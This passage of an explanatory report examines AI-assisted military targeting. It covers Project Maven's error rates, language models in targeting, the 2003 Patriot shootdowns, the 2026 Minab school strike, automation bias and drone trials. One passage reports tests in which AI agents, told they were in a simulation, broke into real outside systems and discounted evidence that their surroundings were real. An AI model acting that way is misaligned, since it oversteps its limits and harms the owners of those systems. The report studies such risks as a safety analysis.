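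The right weight for each kind of mistake depends on what an alert leads to. If it goes to an analyst, a missed tank might have a weight of 100 and a false alarm, which only takes up the analyst's time, a weight of 1. The model's mistakes in the town then total about 150, against 1,000 for a program that never raises an alert, so the model is useful as an aid to analysts. If each alert leads straight to a strike, a false alarm might have a weight of 100 and a missed tank a weight of 1. The model's total is then about 4,950, against 10 for the program that never raises an alert, which makes the model far too dangerous to fire a weapon.

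Experience with Maven is consistent with this arithmetic, though weak models also contributed to its errors. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong in early use in Somalia. According to The Economist's review, long after Maven reached Ukraine it still made ten incorrect detections per square kilometre assessed. At that rate, it would produce 1,000 false alerts over 100 square kilometres. If 50 tanks were hidden there and the software found them all, fewer than one alert in 20 would be correct.

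An alert can also prevent a wrong strike. Just before one planned drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the Maven team ran the same video through its software, it detected the man in less than a second. A false alert of this kind usually only delays the strike, so a high false-alarm rate is much easier to accept. Kraus reports that one member of the Maven team argued that wider use of AI would have saved the ten civilians killed by a US drone strike in Kabul in 2021, in which Maven played no part. That is possible, but only if the software had recognized the civilians and the commander had acted on the alert in time.

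### Language models and agents

Maven now includes language models as well as vision models. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026), an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, the language models can search thousands of detections for patterns and help analysts interpret an opponent's intentions and develop plans. Military Times adds that the system uses a language model to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes. A false statement from a language model can therefore affect a targeting decision as much as a false label from a vision model.

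A language model produces text that is likely given its training, and likely text can be false. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a model that read about a surgeon who was a boy's father but answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother, which is the answer to a famous riddle that appeared in many versions in its training text. A model used for targeting might similarly describe a building as a headquarters because 50 old reports list it as one, even though a new report lists it as a school. Outdated records also mislead people, as they reportedly did before a US missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026.

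A fluent summary can also hide uncertainty in the original data. If a language model receives ten alerts from the town above and reports ten launchers, a commander would have no reason to suspect that only one or two of the alerts are probably right. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025), by Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, therefore lists the handling of uncertainty among the properties that engineers should check wherever a machine passes information to a person.

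Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) describes a US Air Force exercise in which AI tools wrote ten plans for striking a set of targets in about eight seconds. Human staff took about 16 minutes to write three. Some of the AI's plans looked plausible but would not have worked. If officers needed five minutes to check each AI plan, checking all ten would take 50 minutes, longer than the staff took to write their three.

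In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, Cummings (2026), an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, argues that generative AI, including language models, is highly unsuitable for weapons because it invents facts, reasons poorly about space, cannot do mathematics reliably and cannot check its own work. Most of the paper's evidence dates from 2024 or earlier, and some of it no longer applies. Some models now write long machine-checked proofs, which shows that they can do mathematics. The paper's figure of 53% accuracy on spatial tasks comes from a 2023 paper about models that generate pictures from text, so it is a poor guide to how well a current language model reads a map.

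A plan that confuses the north side of a road with the south side can send a correctly chosen weapon to the wrong building. A developer who wants to use a current model would need to measure how often it makes this spatial mistake on military maps, with incomplete reports and under time pressure. The developer could not infer that rate from the model's success in mathematics or from GPT-4's failures.

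AI agents can misjudge their situation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes tests in which its models broke into real outside systems. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, and the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

A military agent could easily face the same confusion, because armed forces use the same software for exercises and for war. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, for example, has used Maven both in exercises and to pass real targets to Ukraine. An agent that mistook a live network for an exercise might send real coordinates to a real artillery battery. Written instructions are a weak safeguard, since the instructions in the cybersecurity tests were wrong. A stronger safeguard would be a switch outside the agent's control that disconnects real weapons during exercises.

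### When every part works as designed

Some wrong targeting decisions involve no faulty component. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), Manson recounts how a targeting device ran out of battery in Afghanistan in 2001 while US troops were calling in a strike. When it came back on, it gave its own position instead of the enemy's, and the strike hit the Americans. The device contained no machine learning, and each part arguably worked correctly. It is sensible for a navigation device to show its own position at start-up, and the weapon went to the coordinates it received. The danger arose because the battery failed after the device had measured the target's position but before it had reported it.

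Learned components add new ways for unforeseen conditions to produce wrong targeting decisions. During the 2019 raid in Syria in which the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi died, Maven detected a vehicle that people watching the area had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the attack killed two farm labourers on their way home and maimed a third. The US military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review. If Shabibi's account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but detecting a vehicle does not establish that it is a threat, and people can mistake an unexpected alert near a raid for evidence of one.

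Small changes can also grow as they pass from one program to the next. Maven's first models in Somalia judged each video frame separately, so the marks around objects flickered and distracted the analysts, who soon stopped using the software. Marks flicker like this when a model's confidence moves back and forth across the threshold for displaying them. With a threshold of 50%, readings of 52%, 48%, 51% and 49% make a mark appear, vanish, reappear and vanish again.

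Larwood and colleagues discuss a remedy called hysteresis, which uses two thresholds. The mark might appear above 60% and disappear only below 40%, so the four readings would change nothing. The drawback is a slower response when an object actually enters or leaves the scene. Without such damping, one unstable program can amplify the instability of another. For example, a reading of 51% might add a sixth vehicle to a group, a second program might then classify the group as a missile battery, and a third might move it to the top of the target list.

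The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a general theory of such accidents in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that serious accidents are to be expected in systems that have both complex interaction and tight coupling. Complex interaction means that parts affect each other in ways operators cannot foresee or see at the time. Tight coupling means that each step follows the last so quickly or rigidly that there is little chance to intervene. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, even if they are rare.

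Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the command to close. Other readings suggested that the reactor had too much water, so the operators reduced the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

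On this theory, extra safety devices may not help, because each adds new interactions. After the 2001 strike, for example, engineers could have made the device reject any target within 500 metres of its own position. That would have prevented the accident, but it could also delay help for a unit with enemy soldiers 200 metres away. An override would avoid that delay, but troops in a hurry might use it by habit.

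Other researchers objected that some organizations run complex, tightly coupled technology for years with very few accidents. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants, and called them high-reliability organizations. Their crews train constantly, check each other's work, report small errors before they grow, and let even junior people stop an operation that looks unsafe. The US Navy's submarines are another strong example. The Navy lost 16 to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, then introduced SUBSAFE, a programme that requires documented evidence for every part that keeps the water out. No submarine certified under it has sunk.

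Political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. He found more close calls than the optimists would expect. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard in Minnesota shot at an intruder, probably a bear, on a fence and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the warning into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. Someone drove onto the runway and stopped them in time.

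Scharre's CNAS report applied this debate to autonomous weapons, where the objection to Perrow is harder to defend. A carrier crew launches aircraft in peacetime much as it would in war, so it can practise the real task every day. The crew of an AI-enabled weapon may not encounter an opponent's real camouflage and deception until battle. SUBSAFE covers hulls and pipes, which change slowly, whereas an army may retrain a vision model every few weeks. An autonomous weapon also has no equivalent of the driver on the runway unless its designers leave time for one. Even with human crews, US Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

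Armed forces can still adopt many practices from organizations with good safety records. They can require troops to read coordinates back, collect reports of near misses without punishing those who make them, and give operators the authority to halt an attack. They can also loosen the coupling between steps by adding time between them. If a weapon waits 30 seconds between identifying a truck and attacking it, someone may have time to notice that the truck is delivering bread. A weapon defending a ship cannot wait that long when a missile is ten seconds away.

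### How far the comparison with self-driving cars carries

Because armed forces publish little about how their AI fails, Cummings looks to self-driving cars, whose makers must report crashes to the US road-safety regulator. The analysis sorts crashes in California in 2023 into four categories:

| Kind of crash | Share | Counterpart in a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Possible false detection: the car brakes for nothing and the vehicle behind hits it | 50% | The weapon detects a target that is not there |
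| Unexpected action by someone else | 33% | A soldier surrenders, or a child runs toward the target |
| Missed detection | 10% | A camouflaged tank or a civilian goes undetected |
| Planning mistake | 7% | The weapon identifies the target but attacks at the wrong moment |

According to Cummings, developers had anticipated only missed detections and planning mistakes, which made up 17% of the crashes. The other 83% fell into categories that emerged once the cars were on real roads. This is the most useful finding for weapons because it suggests that even well-funded engineers designing for ordinary streets did not foresee the main ways their cars would fail. It also supports Cummings's call for physical test ranges.

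The 50% figure is less certain. It is the share of self-driving car crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind, and Cummings infers that many of these cars had braked for obstacles that did not exist. But human drivers are also hit from behind, in about 30% of crashes. At that rate, 50 crashes of other kinds would come with about 21 ordinary rear-end crashes, which leaves 29 of every 100 crashes that false detections might explain. Even those may have another cause, since a car that rarely hits others will be the one hit in a larger share of its crashes.

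The share of crashes from each cause also doesn't measure how often crashes happen. Whatever the mix of causes, Waymo's cars have far fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers, as the previous section shows. Weapons testers can use the categories to decide what to look for, but not to predict how many strikes will go wrong.

Software that handles each event separately can fail when events occur in sequence, as a crash in San Francisco in October 2023 illustrates. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The car detected her and braked, but still hit her. Its motion sensors registered the collision just after its camera detected her, but it had no sensor to detect a person underneath it. It then pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. According to Cummings, the car's software had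 also predicted a collision at least seven seconds in advance, yet the car sped up.

A drone could make a similar mistake if a family walked into a building it was about to attack. Once the family was out of sight, a program that considered only the current image would detect no civilians. Engineers can prevent this by making the software keep a record of people who disappear from view, but they first have to realize that the weapon needs such a record. Cruise's engineers had not prepared their car for a pedestrian underneath it.

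The comparison with self-driving cars is too pessimistic in one respect, because a weapon can usually hold fire when the situation is unclear. If the target is a parked truck, the main drawback is a missed opportunity to strike. A car in traffic has no completely safe option, since braking suddenly can also cause a crash. But a weapon faces an opponent who wants it to fail, whereas other drivers generally want to avoid a collision.

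Self-driving cars also differ from autonomous weapons in their access to remote help. Cummings points out that every self-driving car company relies on people who interpret confusing scenes for the cars or take control. This does not rule out every claim that AI drives better than humans, because crash records still describe what happened on the road, but those records cover cars with human help available. A drone that must identify its own target because jamming has cut its radio link would lose that help when it needed it. The cars' safety record is therefore weakest as evidence for the weapons that armed forces most want to make autonomous.

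## Can a human operator catch the machine's mistakes?

Operators can catch a machine's mistake if they have enough time to check and some information that the machine did not supply. American Patriot crews had very little of either when they shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. The people who prepared the 2026 strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran, had days to check, and satellite images showed that the site had changed, but the target still passed every review.

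### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system. Its radar tracks aircraft and missiles, its computer classifies each one by speed, height and path, and it can fire with or without an operator's command. In 2003 it classified objects by written rules and had no learned component.

On 23 March 2003, three days after the invasion of Iraq began, a British Tornado bomber was returning to its base in Kuwait. The UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, which reported in 2004, reconstructed the sequence:

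1. As the Tornado began its descent, its path matched the Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes on radars.
2. The crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at the battery.
3. The crew sent the radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. The board thought the Tornado's transponder had probably lost power.
4. The crew had about a minute to decide. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.
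5. The crew fired in self-defence and killed both men aboard.

A human made this decision, but the crew had almost nothing to check the computer's label against. The missing reply seemed to confirm the label, but neither a missile nor a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder would reply. The board found that the criteria were far too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. It also found that training had not prepared the crew to recognize false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft when it changed course.

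A day later, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16. The pilot fired at the radar and damaged it, but nobody was hurt.

On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. *Army of None* (Scharre, 2018) reports that the computer displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, possibly because Patriot radars were interfering with each other. The crew had kept its launchers on standby so that a person would decide whether to fire. When a superior ordered the launchers made ready, the software was still in automatic mode and fired at once, without an order to fire. The crew had not realized that taking the launchers off standby would launch the missiles.

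A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, criticized Patriot's identification equipment, its poor picture of the surrounding airspace and its largely automatic way of operating, which suited heavy missile attacks. In the war, Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board estimated that those sorties gave Patriot units millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. If the computer mislabelled one in every 100,000 observations, a million observations would produce ten false missiles, more than the number of real ones. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft.

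### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. The school was next to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

Satellite images show how the site changed, and a UN fact-finding mission attributed the attack to the United States. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so most details of the decisions come from anonymous officials. Bloomberg interviewed people who worked on the inquiry, and the Los Angeles Times ran the resulting article as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). CNN's sources gave a partly different account, which Cohen summarizes in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

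| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The school building is still part of the military compound | Satellite images |
| 2016–2018 | A fence and separate entrance appear, then painted walls and a football pitch | Satellite images |
| 2019 | An analyst notices the changes and records them in a system with no link to the main target database | Officials, to Bloomberg |
| February 2026 | The site enters the Maven Smart System as a Guard facility and becomes a recommended first-day target | Officials, to Bloomberg |
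| February 2026 | Commanders set aside warnings that intelligence on targets is badly out of date | Sources, to CNN |
| 28 February 2026 | Two cruise missiles hit the school | UN mission |

The analyst's note got lost partly because the databases were old. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the main one dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry, and that its replacement is years late. Reviewers looked at the building several times without correcting the entry. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked why the site "continued to be revalidated" after the analyst raised concerns. Each review may have made the entry look more trustworthy without adding new information.

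The opening attack struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Staff had started updating the records beforehand but did not finish. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that, according to CNN's sources, staff began with mobile and more threatening sites and left fixed ones for later. That order makes sense if the main worry is that a target has moved, but it is riskier if civilians may have moved in beside a fixed target.

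Officials told Bloomberg that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. Some people at US Central Command, which ran the attack, relied on it too much and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why those people expected this. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but added that users often come to understand a tool differently from what the contract says.

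The Bloomberg and CNN accounts suggest different human mistakes. In Bloomberg's, staff relied on software for a warning it did not give. According to CNN's sources, the target-development platform did give warnings, and senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true, since the warnings may have been in one program while staff relied on another. But training people to distrust machines would help only with the first mistake, because commanders who ignored a correct warning needed to trust the machine more.

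Staff cuts removed another check. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one and did not review the site. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory, and Bloomberg's sources did not know whether one would have raised doubts about the target.

Former military officials told Semafor that people and stale data, not AI, were to blame for the school strike. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, argues that AI would probably have avoided the mistake, because a closer look at satellite images or an internet search would have revealed the school. The evidence that this information was available is strong, since the school even appeared in Iranian business listings. But the article appeared in March, six months before people involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg about excessive reliance on Maven. It also describes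 what an AI system could have done if someone had assigned it the search, and nobody is known to have done so.

None of these accounts says that software ordered the attack. Retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). If he is right, the requirement for human approval was met but did not protect the school. The New Indian Express, summarizing Bloomberg's reporting, notes that intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders all worked from the same wrong classification.

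The death toll is also uncertain. EconoTimes gives the UN mission's figure as 157 dead, including 123 children. Amnesty International counted 156, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported at least 168 children and 14 teachers, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths. Part of the disagreement may arise because UN human rights chief Volker Türk (2026) used 168 for pupils and staff together. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* says three missiles hit the compound, not two.

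The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. In July President Trump said that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces might have led to the strike, but he doubted that anyone could reach a firm conclusion. In October, Pentagon officials planned to withhold the inquiry's report until after the midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Cohen's sources say Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the interviews had revealed, while other commanders were still launching strikes and could have used the lessons.

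### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when other evidence contradicts it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), in which students watched instruments in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer that usually warned them of events. When it missed one, they responded correctly only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no computer. When the computer recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though other instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

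The first result matters for Minab because people who expect a warning may stop looking for problems themselves, and then take the absence of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong.

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), the best-known study with a military task, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones. Participants received advice attributed to either an AI system or a human analyst, and the experimenters varied how competent the adviser sounded. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew the most.

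An army that gives its officers a short introduction to AI might therefore move them from too little trust to too much. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey, so the study cannot show how a trained crew behaves when a missile symbol appears on its screen during a night shift.

Holbrook and colleagues raised the imagined stakes in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). In two experiments, 558 people had to remember whether briefly shown images depicted enemies or civilians, then decide whether to fire a simulated drone's missile. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they usually reversed their decision. Their accuracy fell from about 70% before the advice to about 50%, no better than chance, after it. The images were deliberately hard to remember, so participants had good reason to doubt themselves.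 The effect would probably be smaller among people who could look at the target again.

A machine's mistakes can mislead trained professionals too. In a 2025 trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed written cases and could consult advice from a language model. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others. The trial was small, but its participants were experts working in their own field, so it is a better guide to trained officers than a survey of the public.

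All these experiments measure what happens when advice is wrong. A machine that is usually right may still improve decisions overall. Suppose officers working alone identify 85% of targets correctly. With software, they are right 98% of the time when its advice is correct and 35% of the time when it is wrong. If the software is right in 95 cases out of 100, the officers' accuracy rises to

0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.35 ≈ 0.95

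If new conditions reduce the software's accuracy to 60%, the officers' accuracy falls to about 73%, which is lower than when they work alone. So an army would want to know how accurate its software is in current conditions before deciding how much its officers should rely on it.

### Seconds per target

How long a reviewer can spend on each target is simple to calculate:

time per target = reviewers × working time ÷ targets

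The table applies this to 1,000 targets, with each reviewer working 12 hours a day and each target going to one reviewer.

| Reviewers | All targets in one day | All targets in four days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 seconds | 2.9 minutes |
| 10 | 7.2 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 50 | 36 minutes | 2.4 hours |

The first row applies to any official who must personally approve every target, however large the staff. In 43 seconds, a commander can read a summary but cannot compare old satellite images with new ones. The second column is probably closer to what happened before the attack on Iran, because officials said staff assessed more than 1,000 potential targets in days. The number of reviewers is not public, and some targets had been on lists for years, so the table can't show how long anyone spent on the school.

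The staff cuts reduced the capacity to check targets for civilians. If each check takes 30 minutes, a team of ten working 12-hour days can check 1,000 targets in just over four days, while one person would need about six weeks.

Abraham (2024) reported in +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* that Israeli officers in Gaza often spent about 20 seconds reviewing a person whom software had marked as a militant, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military disputes this and says its analysts must examine each target independently.

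Faster software could give people more time to check targets, but only if commanders use the saved hours for checking. Suppose a staff used to spend 400 hours preparing a list of 200 targets and 100 hours checking it, or 30 minutes a target. If software does the preparation in minutes, the staff could spend all 500 hours on checks, or two and a half hours a target. If commanders instead ask for 1,000 targets and still allow only 100 hours for checking, each target gets six minutes.

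### People also err without machines

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that served both civil and military aircraft. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter, and the ship's missiles hit it about seven minutes after take-off.

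The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded the airliner climbing within a civil air route, but some crew members reported that it was descending and speeding up as it approached. The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that stress and unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major role. The crew expected an attack and interpreted what they saw accordingly. The equipment also contributed, because the large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude and people had to report it aloud.

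A computer that relied on the recorded altitude might have saved the airliner, so the case counts against the assumption that decisions are safer without machines.

Making this comparison for weapons requires knowing how often people choose wrong targets with and without AI, but no armed force has published either rate. Even a lower error rate may not mean fewer deaths. If AI halved the share of wrong strikes from 2% to 1% but allowed an army to make 1,000 strikes instead of 200, the number of wrong strikes would rise from four to ten. Albergotti recognizes that automation could cause deadly errors on a larger scale.

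### What makes review effective

Reviewers who use the same information can miss the same errors. If 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong and each reviewer catches 80% of the errors, three independent reviewers would let through about one error in every six lists (20 × 0.2³ = 0.16 per list). But if all 20 errors come from outdated entries in a database that every reviewer trusts, the three may catch none of them. An effective second reviewer would start from a recent image, a public map or a report from someone near the site, and see the database's label for the target only afterwards.

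Skitka and colleagues found in a later experiment that two-person crews were no better than individuals at resisting a computer's errors. Training about automation bias made participants less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no better at noticing what the computer had missed. In another study, people who expected to have to justify the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both types. This suggests it would help to name the person who checked each target and record what evidence they used, although an experiment with students is weak evidence of how a headquarters would perform in war.

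Targets based on old records need a stronger safeguard than a warning. Software could block any fixed target that lacked a recent image and a comparison with earlier ones, unless a named senior officer gave a written reason for an exception. That would have slowed the opening attack on Iran. The delay would have mattered less for a building than for a mobile launcher, because a building would still be there the next day. Targets that might move would need a different rule, such as requiring a recent sighting.

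Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions have already caught some anomalies. They can help with a case like Minab only if they draw on information outside the original record. Staff who know about them may also check less carefully themselves. Shanahan, Project Maven's first director, warned in Albergotti's article that people could rely too heavily on the machine's outputs and cut short their own review.

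An army can test how well its reviewers catch mistakes. Airport X-ray machines sometimes insert a fake image of a weapon to test whether the screener notices it. A headquarters could do the same in exercises with targets it knows are wrong, including plausible ones such as a former barracks that is now a clinic. By the zero-failure rule, if reviewers caught all 59 out of 59 such errors, the army could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than one in 20. The result would hold only for similar errors and a similar workload, so the exercise would have to run at wartime pace.

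When a Patriot crew has a minute to decide, people have to make most of the useful judgements beforehand. They can narrow the criteria to the missiles an opponent actually has, set safe routes for returning aircraft and keep automatic fire off unless a heavy attack is likely. Scharre describes how US Navy captains do some of this with Aegis by setting and testing the rules for automatic engagement in advance and deciding when to switch them on. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who studied the 2003 shootdowns, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that people are bad at watching a machine for hours and then taking over instantly. He thought crews needed much more expertise to supervise the system than the Army's routine drills gave them.

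## How have AI-enabled weapons performed in trials and in war?

In Ukraine, drones that steer themselves through the last stretch of flight reportedly hit their targets several times as often as drones that a pilot flies all the way. American trials have gone less smoothly. When a cause of failure was reported, it was usually a battery, a radio link, ordinary software or a human mistake. In some of these trials, soldiers flew the drones by hand, so learned models had few chances to fail.

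### Drone boats off California

US Navy tests of small unmanned boats went wrong in May, June and July 2025. The boats were being tested for Replicator, a $1 billion Pentagon programme that aimed to field thousands of drones within two years.

The boats in the May test ran Lattice, control software from the defence company Anduril. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, reported that boats rejected their commands and idled as the Navy was launching 30 of them, and that crews were still towing the idled boats to shore at nine the next morning. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* puts the number of idled boats at over a dozen. Drifting boats endanger other vessels, although stopping is often the safest response to a command that a boat cannot use. Four sailors warned in a follow-up report of "extreme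 risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected the software's configuration. Anduril blames a software fault that it fixed before testing resumed, according to Chomsky, in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*.

The accident on 23 June happened while a support boat was towing a drone boat out of harbour with the drone boat's autonomy mode locked off. According to a passage from Manson's book reprinted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026), an operator on the dock accidentally sent a command that released the lock, and the autonomy software switched on. The software was set to keep the drone boat 80 metres from every other object, which was impossible while it was tied to the towboat. The drone boat sped away, swerved from side to side and capsized the towboat, throwing its captain into the water. It then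 turned and came back toward him, for reasons that remain unclear, until another captain steered between them.

The distance rule makes sense on the open sea, but the software made no exception for a boat under tow, and the captain had no way to take control. These flaws were enough to cause the accident without a faulty learned model. Engineers later added a physical button that blocks accidental commands and made the boats display their current mode. L3Harris, which supplied the autonomy software, said the operator was not its employee. The Navy's public statement, in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, mentioned only an inadvertent command that turned the engine on.

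In July a drone boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another drone boat hit its side and vaulted over its deck. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) used the video to identify the stalled boat as Saronic's and the other as BlackSea's. In a Reuters investigation carried by TRT World, a person with direct knowledge blamed both this accident and the capsizing on software failures and human error, including failed communication between the boats' own systems and the separate autonomy software. The Pentagon then indefinitely paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris. It gave no public reason, so the pause does not show whose software was at fault in the collision.

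Replicator delivered hundreds of drones by its deadline in August 2025. Manson writes that its creators were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an unmanned vessel.

### Anduril's other trials

Late in 2025, news organizations reported several more failures in tests of Anduril's products. The table combines incidents from Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*, The Daily Upside and Chomsky. The detail about the nail comes from The Daily Wire's *Crashed Drones From Defense Startup Highlight American Ingenuity, Not Failure*, which is sympathetic to the company.

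| Incident | Reported cause |
|---|---|
| Ghost X, a small helicopter drone, spins and crashes near soldiers in Germany, January 2025 | Hardware: a rotor |
| Engine of an unmanned fighter suffers damage before a test flight, August 2025 | Hardware: a nail |
| Interceptor drone crashes in Oregon and starts a 22-acre fire, August 2025 | None given |
| Altius, a winged drone, falls 8,000 feet after an aircraft releases it, November 2025 | None given |
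| A second Altius spirals to the ground, November 2025 | None given |
| Altius launch tube recoils dangerously, date not given | Software; the drone flew two days later |

Anduril replied that it fails "a lot" because it runs thousands of tests a year, and that the reported failures are a tiny fraction of those tests. It said 13 Army units had flown the Ghost X drone for more than 1,200 hours, and that one brigade with the drone performed "300 percent more effectively" against its opponents in exercises than units without it. That comparison suggests the drone is useful, but it doesn't show how often the drone fails or whether another drone would have helped as much.

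The Altius's failure rate is also unknown. Anduril told Reuters that the drone had flown more than 2,000 hours, but Reuters could not determine how many flights had failed. If the two crashes in November were the only ones, the rate would be about one per 1,000 hours. If both happened among only ten launches from aircraft, one in five of those launches would have failed.

### Ten days at Fort Irwin

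The US Army's largest recent trial took place at Fort Irwin, in California's Mojave Desert, from 20 to 29 July 2026. Nearly 10,000 American and allied troops tested more than 90 technologies and concepts against a regiment playing the enemy, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise*. The temperature reached 50.5°C.

The Wall Street Journal reported in October that several drones and communication systems had not worked as expected. According to a summary of its report, Sky News Arabia's *تدريبات في الصحراء تكشف نقاط ضعف الأسلحة الأميركية الحديثة*, one Anduril drone had to land because it overheated, and others lost contact with their operators behind mountains. A drone from Theiss UAV Solutions took ten minutes to launch, even after its operators had waited for the battery to charge. Ukrainian soldiers can launch a drone of that size in under a minute.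 According to another summary, Minval Politika's *Стало известно о провале армии США в тестировании военных технологий с ИИ*, wind also blew drones out of control, and troops wrapped antennas in T-shirts soaked in ice water.

These were failures of hardware and radio links. Minval Politika reported that the drones were not fully autonomous and that AI did not help their operators, so the failures provide little evidence about learned models. Soldiers interviewed for DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026) said that some drones could track a target automatically or fly home if they lost the link, but the soldiers identified targets themselves from the video.

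Anduril lists a range of more than 12 miles for the Bolt-M, its small attack drone, but one infantryman had flown it less than half that far. The shortfall was only partly a failure of the drone, which overheated if it stayed up too long. Soldiers also chose to make more flights over shorter distances because they had to share the airspace with other aircraft. The opponent's jammers interfered with the video too, until pilots climbed above their reach.

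The Army kept manufacturers' staff out of the training area so that soldiers would have to manage without them. This made the trial more realistic but the failures harder to explain. A spokesperson for Teledyne, which makes another of the drones, said its staff could not immediately tell operator error from a malfunction and that soldiers had received very little training. Manufacturers blamed inexperienced soldiers and other companies' batteries and radios, according to Kommersant's *Тяжело в учении, нелегко в бою* (2026). Both complaints may be fair, but an army at war would face the same problems.

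The drones also had successes. One platoon was down to a single armoured vehicle on the first day, then used a drone to destroy passing enemy vehicles without revealing its own position. In EIN Presswire's *Seeing Further, Striking Deeper*, the Army describes two scout drones that located a threat and a third munition that struck it. DroneXL (2026) reports that a commander at an earlier exercise at Fort Irwin wanted 42 drones in the air at once and got four, because of batteries, radio interference and limited power, but those four did nearly half of the targeting for the unit's mortars.

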